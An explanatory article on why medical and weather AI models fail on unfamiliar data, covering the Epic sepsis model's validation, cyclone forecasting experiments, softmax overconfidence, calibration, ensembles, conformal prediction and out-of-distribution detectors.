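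Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, while the seed typically moved the result by two or three. Most of the loss was common to all the copies, so a developer could have predicted a large loss but not which copy would lose least. Good results from an earlier version of a model therefore don't guarantee that a retrained version will perform well, and a hospital with an unusual camera has to test the retrained version on photographs from that camera.

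### Sepsis alerts at a new hospital

Patient records contain shortcuts too. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, calculates a patient's risk from the electronic record every 15 minutes. The first version was a weighted sum, much like the last step of the X-ray model, so the complexity of neural networks can't explain its failures.

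Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested that version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic's own fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*).

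Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of those 843, so the model caught one sepsis case that doctors had not treated promptly for every 38 stays with an alert.

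Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also argued that identifying the 183 patients was a benefit, since doctors might otherwise have missed them.

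The last point is fair, although its value depends on how much staff time the other alerts take. The argument about the threshold is weaker, because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss at least as many sepsis cases. The AUROC of 0.63 also doesn't depend on the threshold.

Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. But the team thought Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, was too imprecise, and used another definition of when sepsis began. So the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures can't all be attributed to moving to a new hospital.

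Timing matters because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order may mostly reflect the doctor's suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Like the ink around the moles, antibiotic orders are a shortcut that improves the model's performance on past records but is little use for early warning.

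Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version in outside tests, from slightly worse than guessing to the top of Epic's own range. A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which Michigan Medicine describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Early warnings could be especially useful at those hospitals.

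### What the second version achieved

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past records. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it also learns from a clinical definition of sepsis.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests. At every site it outperformed the old version, which ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

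For comparison, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it had a chance to predict. The last row of the table shows the cases they had to exclude because the patient met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
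|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds matter as much as the AUROCs. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of these cases, perhaps far fewer, and its AUROC would still have been 0.82. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than of Oregon's because sepsis is much rarer among its patients.

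The 60% looks better than it is because it leaves out some cases. At Michigan, it is 60% of only 70% of the sepsis cases, or about 42% of the total. False alarms also remain a burden. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Still, the model's performance held up in a large test outside the company. All four health systems had first trained it on their own records, which may be a big part of the reason, but Wong and colleagues couldn't say how it would perform without that step. Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

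It is hard to say how typical this result is. Azizmalayeri (2026), in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, found that models for intensive care outcomes and for the risk of falls both did worse on patients unlike those in the training data, even where average performance was strong. For most radiology products, there may be no good measurement. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* cites an analysis of 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024. Only 33 had been tested prospectively, which means following new patients rather than looking back at old records.

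### Storms stronger than any in the data

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test of how a model performs outside its training data. Researchers can remove every strong storm from the historical record, train a model on the rest, and see how well it forecasts the real storms that followed.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet with and without strong tropical cyclones in the training data. FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The team trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed the samples with tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above anywhere in the world. For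 others, they removed such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that had reached Category 5, the highest on the scale.

All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so the usual average score did not reveal a problem. But the version trained without storms above Category 2 could not forecast the Category 5 storms. Its training data included plenty of weaker cyclones, but it failed to extrapolate from them to stronger ones.

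The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean did better, showing some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the same idea to Dubai's record rainfall of 2024, which had no precedent in that region but may have closely resembled events in others.

The model that failed on the strongest storms still forecast the rest of the world's weather normally, and training on strong storms in one ocean helped with forecasting them in another. The experiment is limited because it used a single model and tested a jump from Category 2 to Category 5, which is much larger than the step from an old record to a slightly higher new one.

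Models in real use are trained on data that includes strong storms, and they perform much better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather data and a worldwide database of past cyclones. On cyclones from 2023 to 2025, it was on average at least a day ahead of the leading operational models, so its four-day forecast was roughly as good as their three-day forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on Europe's main physics-based forecast by a larger margin near cyclones than globally.

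This doesn't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because a new Category 5 storm is rare but still familiar to these models. Truly unusual weather is still a problem for some models. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues. According to that paper's title, physics-based models outperform AI forecasts of record-breaking extremes.

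A physics-based model has an advantage in such cases because its equations for air, heat and moisture apply to a record storm as well as to an ordinary one. Forecasters can run both kinds of model and examine a storm more closely when the two disagree. No comparable equations predict what pneumonia will look like on a new scanner, so a hospital that wants a second opinion on the model's score usually has to ask a radiologist.

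## Why a model's confidence does not mark its limits

Low confidence sometimes warns a hospital about unfamiliar cases, but not reliably. Even when the team accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence, the COVID-19 detector labelled more than half of its unfamiliar films as COVID-19. The formula used to calculate the confidence score explains much of this failure.

### Softmax compares the labels with one another

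The softmax formula turns a model's totals into shares by dividing each label's e^z, where z is the label's total, by the sum of e^z over all the labels. In the earlier example, totals of 2, 1 and 0 for pneumonia, heart failure and normal gave shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A second film with totals of −8, −9 and −10 would get exactly the same shares, because subtracting 10 from every total multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. The second film may contain much weaker evidence for all three labels, but the division removes that information. A share of 0.67 only means that pneumonia is ahead of the other two labels by a certain margin, which can be large even if none of the labels fits.

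With two labels, the leading label's share is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two totals. A model with a single pneumonia score uses the same formula, with its one total as the gap. Ordinary training doesn't fix the problem, because developers adjust the weights to raise the share of the right label on each training film, and "none of these" is never the right label.

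### Why confidence can rise with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for a very common kind of neural network, the network's confidence approaches 100% as inputs move far enough from the training data. These networks use ReLUs (rectified linear units), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged.

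Each label's total is a linear function of the input as long as no ReLU switches between outputting zero and passing its number on. The switching points divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear inside each one. Suppose we multiply any input x by a growing factor α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. Because there are finitely many regions, and a straight line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, every total changes at a constant rate as α grows, and so does the gap between any two totals. The gap between the two leading labels keeps widening unless their totals change at exactly the same rate.

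Suppose there are two labels and the gap in that last region is 2α. The confidence is then 88% when α is 1, 98% when α is 2, and over 99.99% when α is 5. It rises because the input becomes more extreme, even though the input fits the label no better.

The theorem requires the network to be piecewise linear up to the softmax step, which allows most standard image-processing layers. It also requires that no two labels have identical weights on the input within any linear region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect almost any normally trained network to meet. Under these conditions, for almost every input x and any small ε, scaling x by some α gives one label a share of at least 1 − ε.

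The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to X-rays, whose brightness values usually run from 0 to 1. It is more relevant to models that use blood test results, because the same reasoning works along any straight line and a result in the wrong units can be dozens of times too large.

A network can still be highly confident about noise images whose brightness values are within the valid range. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the brightness values back into that range. Each of the four networks they had trained in the ordinary way still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

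Real images gave less extreme results. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 99% confidence on new digits, 82% on handwritten letters and 65% on pictures of clothing. Some letters look like digits, but 82% is still very high for a network with no labels for letters.

The team lowered this confidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers on these images and slightly altered versions of them. In a network trained on ten kinds of everyday photograph, average confidence on pictures of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on everyday photographs from other categories it stayed at 76%. The method helped with far-OOD images but did not help with near-OOD ones, which are the bigger worry in medicine.

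### Calibration at a new hospital

A model is calibrated only for a particular group of cases. Outside that group, a doctor can't assume that answers given with 80% confidence will be right 80% of the time.

Suppose 10,000 patients come to an emergency department where 10% have pneumonia, and a model gives 100 of their chest X-rays a score of about 0.8. If 80 of those 100 patients have pneumonia, the score is well calibrated. At a screening clinic, only 1% of patients have pneumonia. Even if X-rays with and without pneumonia look the same as before, 10,000 clinic patients will produce about 8 X-rays with pneumonia and 22 without it at that score. The score is still 0.8, but the true chance of pneumonia is about 27%. A hospital can correct for this if it knows how common the disease is. A new scanner is harder to correct for, since nobody knows in advance how it will change the scores.

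Researchers often measure the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into buckets by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bucket, and average these differences, weighting each by the number of answers in its bucket. If half the answers have 90% confidence but only 80% of them are right, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% of them are right, the ECE is 0.05.

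The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides every total by the same number T before the softmax step. If T is 2, the shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Developers choose T using held-out familiar cases, so the scaling corrects the average overconfidence on those cases. It can't prevent the effect that Hein and colleagues described, because if the gap between the totals keeps growing, the top share still approaches 1 for any fixed T.

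Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested temperature scaling and several other methods on increasingly unfamiliar data. Good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over. Temperature scaling still helped on distorted everyday photographs, but calibration error grew as the distortion got stronger. On ad-click data, temperature scaling raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113.

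Later medical results look similar. The table gives ECEs from *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* and *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, which covers three models for diabetic retinopathy.

| Task | Correction | Familiar data | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
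| Diabetic retinopathy | Temperature scaling | 0.014–0.022 | 0.086–0.149 |
| Skin lesions | Temperature scaling for each class | 0.034 | 0.116 |
| Electrocardiograms | None | 0.124 | 0.210 |

Temperature scaling helped somewhat on the outside skin images, where the expected calibration error had been 0.211 before scaling, but it barely helped the retinopathy models.

A low ECE can also mislead. The retinopathy model with the lowest ECE on outside data, 0.086, gave many photographs a score close to 0.5 and was right about half the time on them. Those scores were well calibrated but of no use to a patient. The model did worse on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. It scored 0.185, compared with 0.127 for one of the other models, where lower is better.

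Conversely, a model can rank cases well but give wrong probabilities. A thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* had an AUROC near 0.90 on outside patients, but the number who had the outcome was only 61% of the number the model predicted.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test, with 420 models and eight tasks. Four of the tasks were medical, using chest X-rays, retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides from other scanners, hospitals or laboratories. For single models, the most reliable fix was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the tasks, to the familiar images used for calibration, and to mark every label as equally likely for them. About one texture for every ten familiar images usually worked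 well.

This improved calibration on the unfamiliar data but often made it worse on familiar data. The trade-off makes sense for temperature scaling, because a T that lowers confidence on textures also lowers it on everything else. A hospital can't easily choose a method by testing on its own past cases. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), which tests medical models that link images with text, the methods that calibrated best on familiar retinal photographs were often not the best on outside ones.

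### Two kinds of uncertainty

A score near 0.5 usually means that the film is ambiguous. The image may be blurred, or early pneumonia and mild heart failure may look the same at this stage, so a panel of radiologists would disagree about it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the cases themselves, so more training films wouldn't help much.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If the training data contained no X-rays of children, many different sets of weights would fit the data equally well but give different answers on a child's X-ray. Adding children's X-rays would reduce this uncertainty. A single network has only one set of weights, so its softmax score can't show how much the answers from other sets would have differed.

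Two popular methods try to estimate that disagreement. A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units at each step of training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same film through the network many times, with different units missing each time. According to *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025), Gal and Ghahramani introduced Monte Carlo dropout in 2016, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017.

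Both methods produce a set of scores, and researchers can use entropy to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in them. For a score p on a yes-or-no question, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The entropy of the average score measures the total uncertainty. The average of the members' entropies estimates the part due to ambiguous cases, and the remainder measures disagreement among the members. The table shows this split for three films and an ensemble of four networks.

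| Members' pneumonia scores | Average score | Total | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The first two films have the same average score for different reasons. The third might be a clear case of pneumonia, or it might be a tumour that all four networks mistake for pneumonia.

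### How much ensembles help

Ensembles did best overall in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. The next table shows their ECEs for a standard classifier of everyday photographs, across 80 combinations of distortion type and strength. A quarter of the combinations had a higher ECE than the figure in the last column.

| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 |
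| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 |

An ensemble of five networks was enough for most of the benefit. Ensembles also had the advantage in the newer study by Roschewitz and colleagues, where even ensembles of three were better calibrated on unfamiliar data than single models. The best results came from ensembles of networks adapted from foundation models, which are large models already trained on broad collections of images. The texture trick often made ensembles worse.

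Results on individual medical tasks are also encouraging. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), ensembles and dropout both gave higher uncertainty on scans from an unfamiliar source, where the model outlined tumours less accurately. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), Monte Carlo dropout flagged some chest X-ray answers that were prone to error despite high confidence.

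But disagreement can only reveal errors that the members don't share. They all learn from the same images and labels, and usually have the same design. If ink around a mole or a letter on an X-ray is the best predictor of the training labels, all the members are likely to use it, and they will then make the same errors at a hospital where the ink or letter doesn't predict the diagnosis. In the case of the woman's tumour, no member has a label for cancer, so if the patch strongly resembles pneumonia, they are unlikely to disagree.

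Ovadia and colleagues trained models to sort DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of those classes and sixty others. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were right. Ten networks can average 90% confidence in a label only if at least nine of them each give it a probability of at least 50%, because two networks below 50% would pull the average under 90% even if the other eight were certain. So in more than a third of the ensemble's most confident answers, at least nine of the ten networks favored the same wrong label. That proportion depends on how many unfamiliar sequences were in the mixture, but filtering by the ensemble's confidence clearly didn't remove them all.

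### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, sized to include the right label at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. This rate is called coverage, a term also used for the share of cases that a model answers without deferring. The method works with any model, including a badly calibrated one.

The developers first set aside calibration cases that the model didn't train on, say 19 films with known diagnoses. For each film they calculate 1 minus the share that the model gave to the right label, so a high number means the model did badly. For 90% coverage, they take the 18th smallest of the 19 numbers. If that number is 0.7, the set for a new film includes every label with a share of at least 0.3.

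A film with shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gets a set containing only pneumonia. One with shares of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10 gets a set containing both pneumonia and heart failure, and a doctor has to decide between them. If the cut-off is stricter, a film may get an empty set because none of its labels reaches the cut-off. A hospital can send films with two labels or none to a person.

The 90% comes from ranking the films by their numbers. If the new film comes from the same source as the 19 calibration films, its number is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the set contains the right label. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 20 films is equally probable.

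A film from a new scanner breaks this assumption if its numbers tend to be higher. A change in how common each disease is also breaks it, even if the scanner stays the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this by resampling a familiar test set. The failure is complete with new-class shift, because no set of these three labels can include the woman's tumour.

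The guarantee is also an average over patients. Coverage can be 98% for a common disease and 60% for a rare one and still be 90% overall. Developers can fix this on familiar data by calibrating each label separately, if they have enough cases of each.

### Prostate biopsies in Sweden

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied conformal prediction to an AI system that detects prostate cancer in biopsy images. They trained the system on 6,951 biopsies and used 837 to calibrate the prediction sets, separately for benign tissue and cancer. They set the target coverage at 99.9%.

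On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the system alone made 14 errors, including 10 missed cancers. With conformal prediction, it made one error, labelling a cancer as benign, but it gave both labels to 175 biopsies (22%), which then needed a pathologist.

The 99.9% figure is less certain than it sounds. By the rank argument, a guarantee at that level needs at least 999 calibration cases for each label, but the team had 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, all from 123 men. One error in 794 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%. The improvement over 14 errors is still large.

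The team also tested the system on 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue that were scarce or absent in its training data. The system alone made 44 errors (25%), even though it already used two ensembles of 30 networks each. With conformal prediction there were only 3 errors, but 143 of the biopsies (80%) went to a pathologist. The system alone had classified about 100 of those correctly. The method cleared none of the 108 benign samples that resemble cancer, sending 106 to a pathologist and wrongly labelling the other two as cancer. On tissue this unusual, the method was safe mainly because it referred nearly all the difficult cases.

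When Olsson and colleagues trained the system on images from one brand of scanner and tested it on 449 slides from another, its error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit at every level they tried. The guarantee also failed on biopsies from two outside hospitals.

The researchers suggest using such failures as an alarm. A statistical test could detect the change after 49 biopsies from the new scanner, and after 10 and 12 from the two hospitals. But the alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which patients have wrong results. Measuring an error rate also requires knowing the correct diagnoses, so a pathologist would have to read those first biopsies anyway.

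### Conformal prediction after a shift

The kidney disease models in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) were meant to give each patient a set of possible labels that included the correct one 90% of the time. On patients from another database, the sets included it only 22% to 25% of the time. One model still returned a single label for every patient, so a doctor would have seen no sign of doubt even though about three quarters of its answers were wrong.

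An average may not show where the failures are. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, coverage was close to its target on familiar photographs but too low on two outside collections. In one of these, failures were concentrated among patients with severe disease.

Coverage sometimes holds when the data shifts. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a lymphoma classifier made 129 errors on 789 samples from a measurably different source. With conformal prediction it made 26, which is within the method's 5% error limit. But it is difficult for a hospital to know beforehand whether coverage will hold. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of tabular data and the COVID-19 pandemic, coverage ranged from 12% to 100% across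 tasks with a 90% target. Two standard tests detected a shift in every task, so they couldn't distinguish the tasks where coverage had collapsed from those where it had held.

Some newer methods are designed to restore the guarantee. One approach gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble those at the new site. The weighting requires a good estimate of how the two groups differ, and it can't work for a kind of patient who is missing from the calibration data. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, four conformal methods for pancreatic cancer, including one weighted this way, reached at most 85% coverage against a target of 95%. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that keeps its coverage across a family of shifts, but the developers have to specify that family in advance.

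Another approach uses unlabelled cases from the new site and treats the model's own answers as provisional labels. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) found that this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. They tested it on digits and everyday photographs, so its value in medicine is still unclear.

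The most dependable remedy is to recalibrate with labelled cases from the new site. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did this with 1,000 outside images, and coverage on another 1,000 was 90.2% against a target of 90%. A hospital with a new scanner could do the same if its specialists have time to label the images. Recalibration wouldn't help the woman with the tumour, because the model has no correct label for her film.

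## How unfamiliar inputs are detected

A separate check could still flag the woman's film as unusual. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors reuse numbers the model has already calculated, so a hospital can often add one without retraining the model.

### Fixed rules

The simplest checks are fixed rules that don't use the model. An X-ray file, for example, normally has a header that records the patient's age, the body part and the make of the machine. A short program can use the header to reject X-rays of children, X-rays of hands and X-rays from scanners that the developers never tested. Another rule can measure sharpness or contrast and request a new image if the quality is too poor. Staff can see the reason for every rejection, which is rarely possible with more complicated detectors.

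The rules fail if the header is wrong, for example because a radiographer picked the wrong body part from a menu. They also cover only the problems that somebody anticipated. The woman with the tumour is 58, and her film is a sharp chest image from an approved scanner, so it passes every rule.

### Scores from the model's outputs

The simplest detector that uses the model itself is the maximum softmax probability. The score is the largest p_k, where p_k is the share for label k, and the detector flags films whose score is below a threshold such as 0.7. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced it as a baseline for later methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple scores like this one still tend to match the best methods, even on newer tests.

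Its blind spot comes from the softmax division, which gives the same shares to a film with totals of 2, 1 and 0 as to one with totals of −8, −9 and −10. The energy score keeps the information that the division removes. If z_k is the total for label k, the energy is

E = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K)).

The film with totals of 2, 1 and 0 has an energy of about −2.4, and the other has an energy of about 7.6. High energy means the evidence for every label is weak, so the detector flags films whose energy is above a threshold.

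*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on ten kinds of everyday photograph. The network's confidence, or softmax score, was 1.00 on a familiar photograph and 0.99 on a picture of a house number, but the energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, the softmax score let through 51% of the unfamiliar images and the energy score 33%. The average AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and on pictures of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

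Energy can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the woman's tumour looks very much like pneumonia, the pneumonia total will be high and the energy low, as for a real case of pneumonia. Energy can also be low for inputs far from the training data. The proof by Hein and colleagues implies that the largest total can keep rising as an input moves further from that data, which makes the input look increasingly familiar.

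The method also needs a separate total for each label. A model with a single pneumonia total z behaves like a two-label model whose other total is fixed at 0, so its energy is −log(1 + e^z). That energy is highest when z is very low, so the detector would first flag the films the model rates least likely to show pneumonia.

### Distances between features

The X-ray model reduces a thousand features to a few totals, and signs of an unfamiliar disease may disappear in this last step. Distance methods therefore compare the features themselves. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a film's features lie from those of the training films, relative to how much the training films normally vary.

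The developers run every training film through the model and average the features for each label, which gives one centre μ per label. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies around its centre and which features vary together. For a new film with features f, the squared distance to a centre is

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

The detector takes the distance to the nearest centre and flags the film if that distance is too large.

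Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, and the centre is at (0, 0). A film at (10, 0) has D² = 10²/100 = 1, so its distance is 1. A film at (0, 5) has D² = 5²/1 = 25, so its distance is 5. The first film is twice as far from the centre in a straight line, but its Mahalanobis distance is smaller because it differs in a direction that normally varies widely.

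This is useful if the first feature tracks something harmless, such as brightness. But if a tumour also changes that feature in a film, the detector will treat the change as ordinary variation.

A large number of features can also hide a big change in one of them. Suppose all thousand features vary independently and follow a normal distribution. The squared distances of familiar films then average 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. A tumour that shifts only one feature, by five standard deviations, adds only about 25 to the squared distance, which gives an AUROC of roughly 0.65. A detector that used that feature alone would almost never confuse the two kinds of film, but nobody knows in advance which feature to use.

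Li and colleagues measured this effect on networks trained on photographs from a thousand categories. When they used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

Nearest-neighbour methods drop the assumption that each label's films form a single oval cloud. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), the developers store the features of the training images, scaled so that each list of features has length 1. For a new image with scaled features z, the score is

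r_k = ‖z − z₍k₎‖,

where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest stored image. If k is 10, the detector flags the image when even its tenth-closest neighbour is too far away. Using the tenth rather than the closest prevents one odd training image from making everything near it look familiar.

*Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) compares Mahalanobis distance with nearest-neighbour distance on models that outline the liver in scans. Nearest-neighbour distance did far better on the raw features, which made the team doubt that those features are normally distributed. Mahalanobis distance also worked well after the team compressed the features into fewer dimensions.

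Neither distance can use a difference that the features don't contain. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals almost completely overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training may likewise not teach a pneumonia model what separates pneumonia from a tumour, although in the study by Shi and colleagues the features did contain some information about the hidden diseases.

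### Reconstruction and density models

A hospital can avoid depending on the classifier's features by training a second model on familiar films alone, without labels. This reconstruction model compresses each film into a short list of numbers and redraws the film from that list. It is trained to make the redrawn films as close as possible to the originals. If x is a new film and x̂ the redrawn version, the score is ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared differences at every pixel. A model trained only on familiar films should redraw unfamiliar ones badly, giving them higher scores.

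A small abnormality can raise that sum less than harmless variation does. Suppose the redrawing is normally off by 0.03 at each of the 50,176 points, which gives a score of about 45. A small tumour that covers 200 points, with an error of 0.3 at each, raises the score to about 63. A slightly grainy film of a healthy patient, with an error of 0.04 everywhere, scores about 80. The network may also be flexible enough to redraw the tumour well, in which case the score hardly changes.

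A density model instead estimates p(x), which measures how concentrated the training images are around a given image x, and the detector flags images with low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a density model called Glow on everyday photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it pictures of house numbers. The results were surprising because estimating density seems like the most direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs. The next table shows them in average bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

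| Training images | Familiar test images | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Pictures of clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases the model gave the unfamiliar images a higher density than the images it had trained on. Two other types of density model had the same problem. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow didn't help, and the ranking was wrong throughout training. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give everyday photographs a higher density.

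Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs. The two collections have roughly the same average brightness at each point, but brightness varies less among the house-number images.

A simplified example shows why this raises the density. Suppose an image is 1,000 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training images. If the density model is perfect, the log density of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared numbers. That sum is about 1,000 for a typical training image, so the log density is about the constant minus 500. For foreign images with a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum is about 250 and the log density is about the constant minus 125. A completely flat grey image, with every number equal to 0, has the highest density of all, but images with ordinary contrast are so much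 more numerous that a training collection will almost never contain the flat one.

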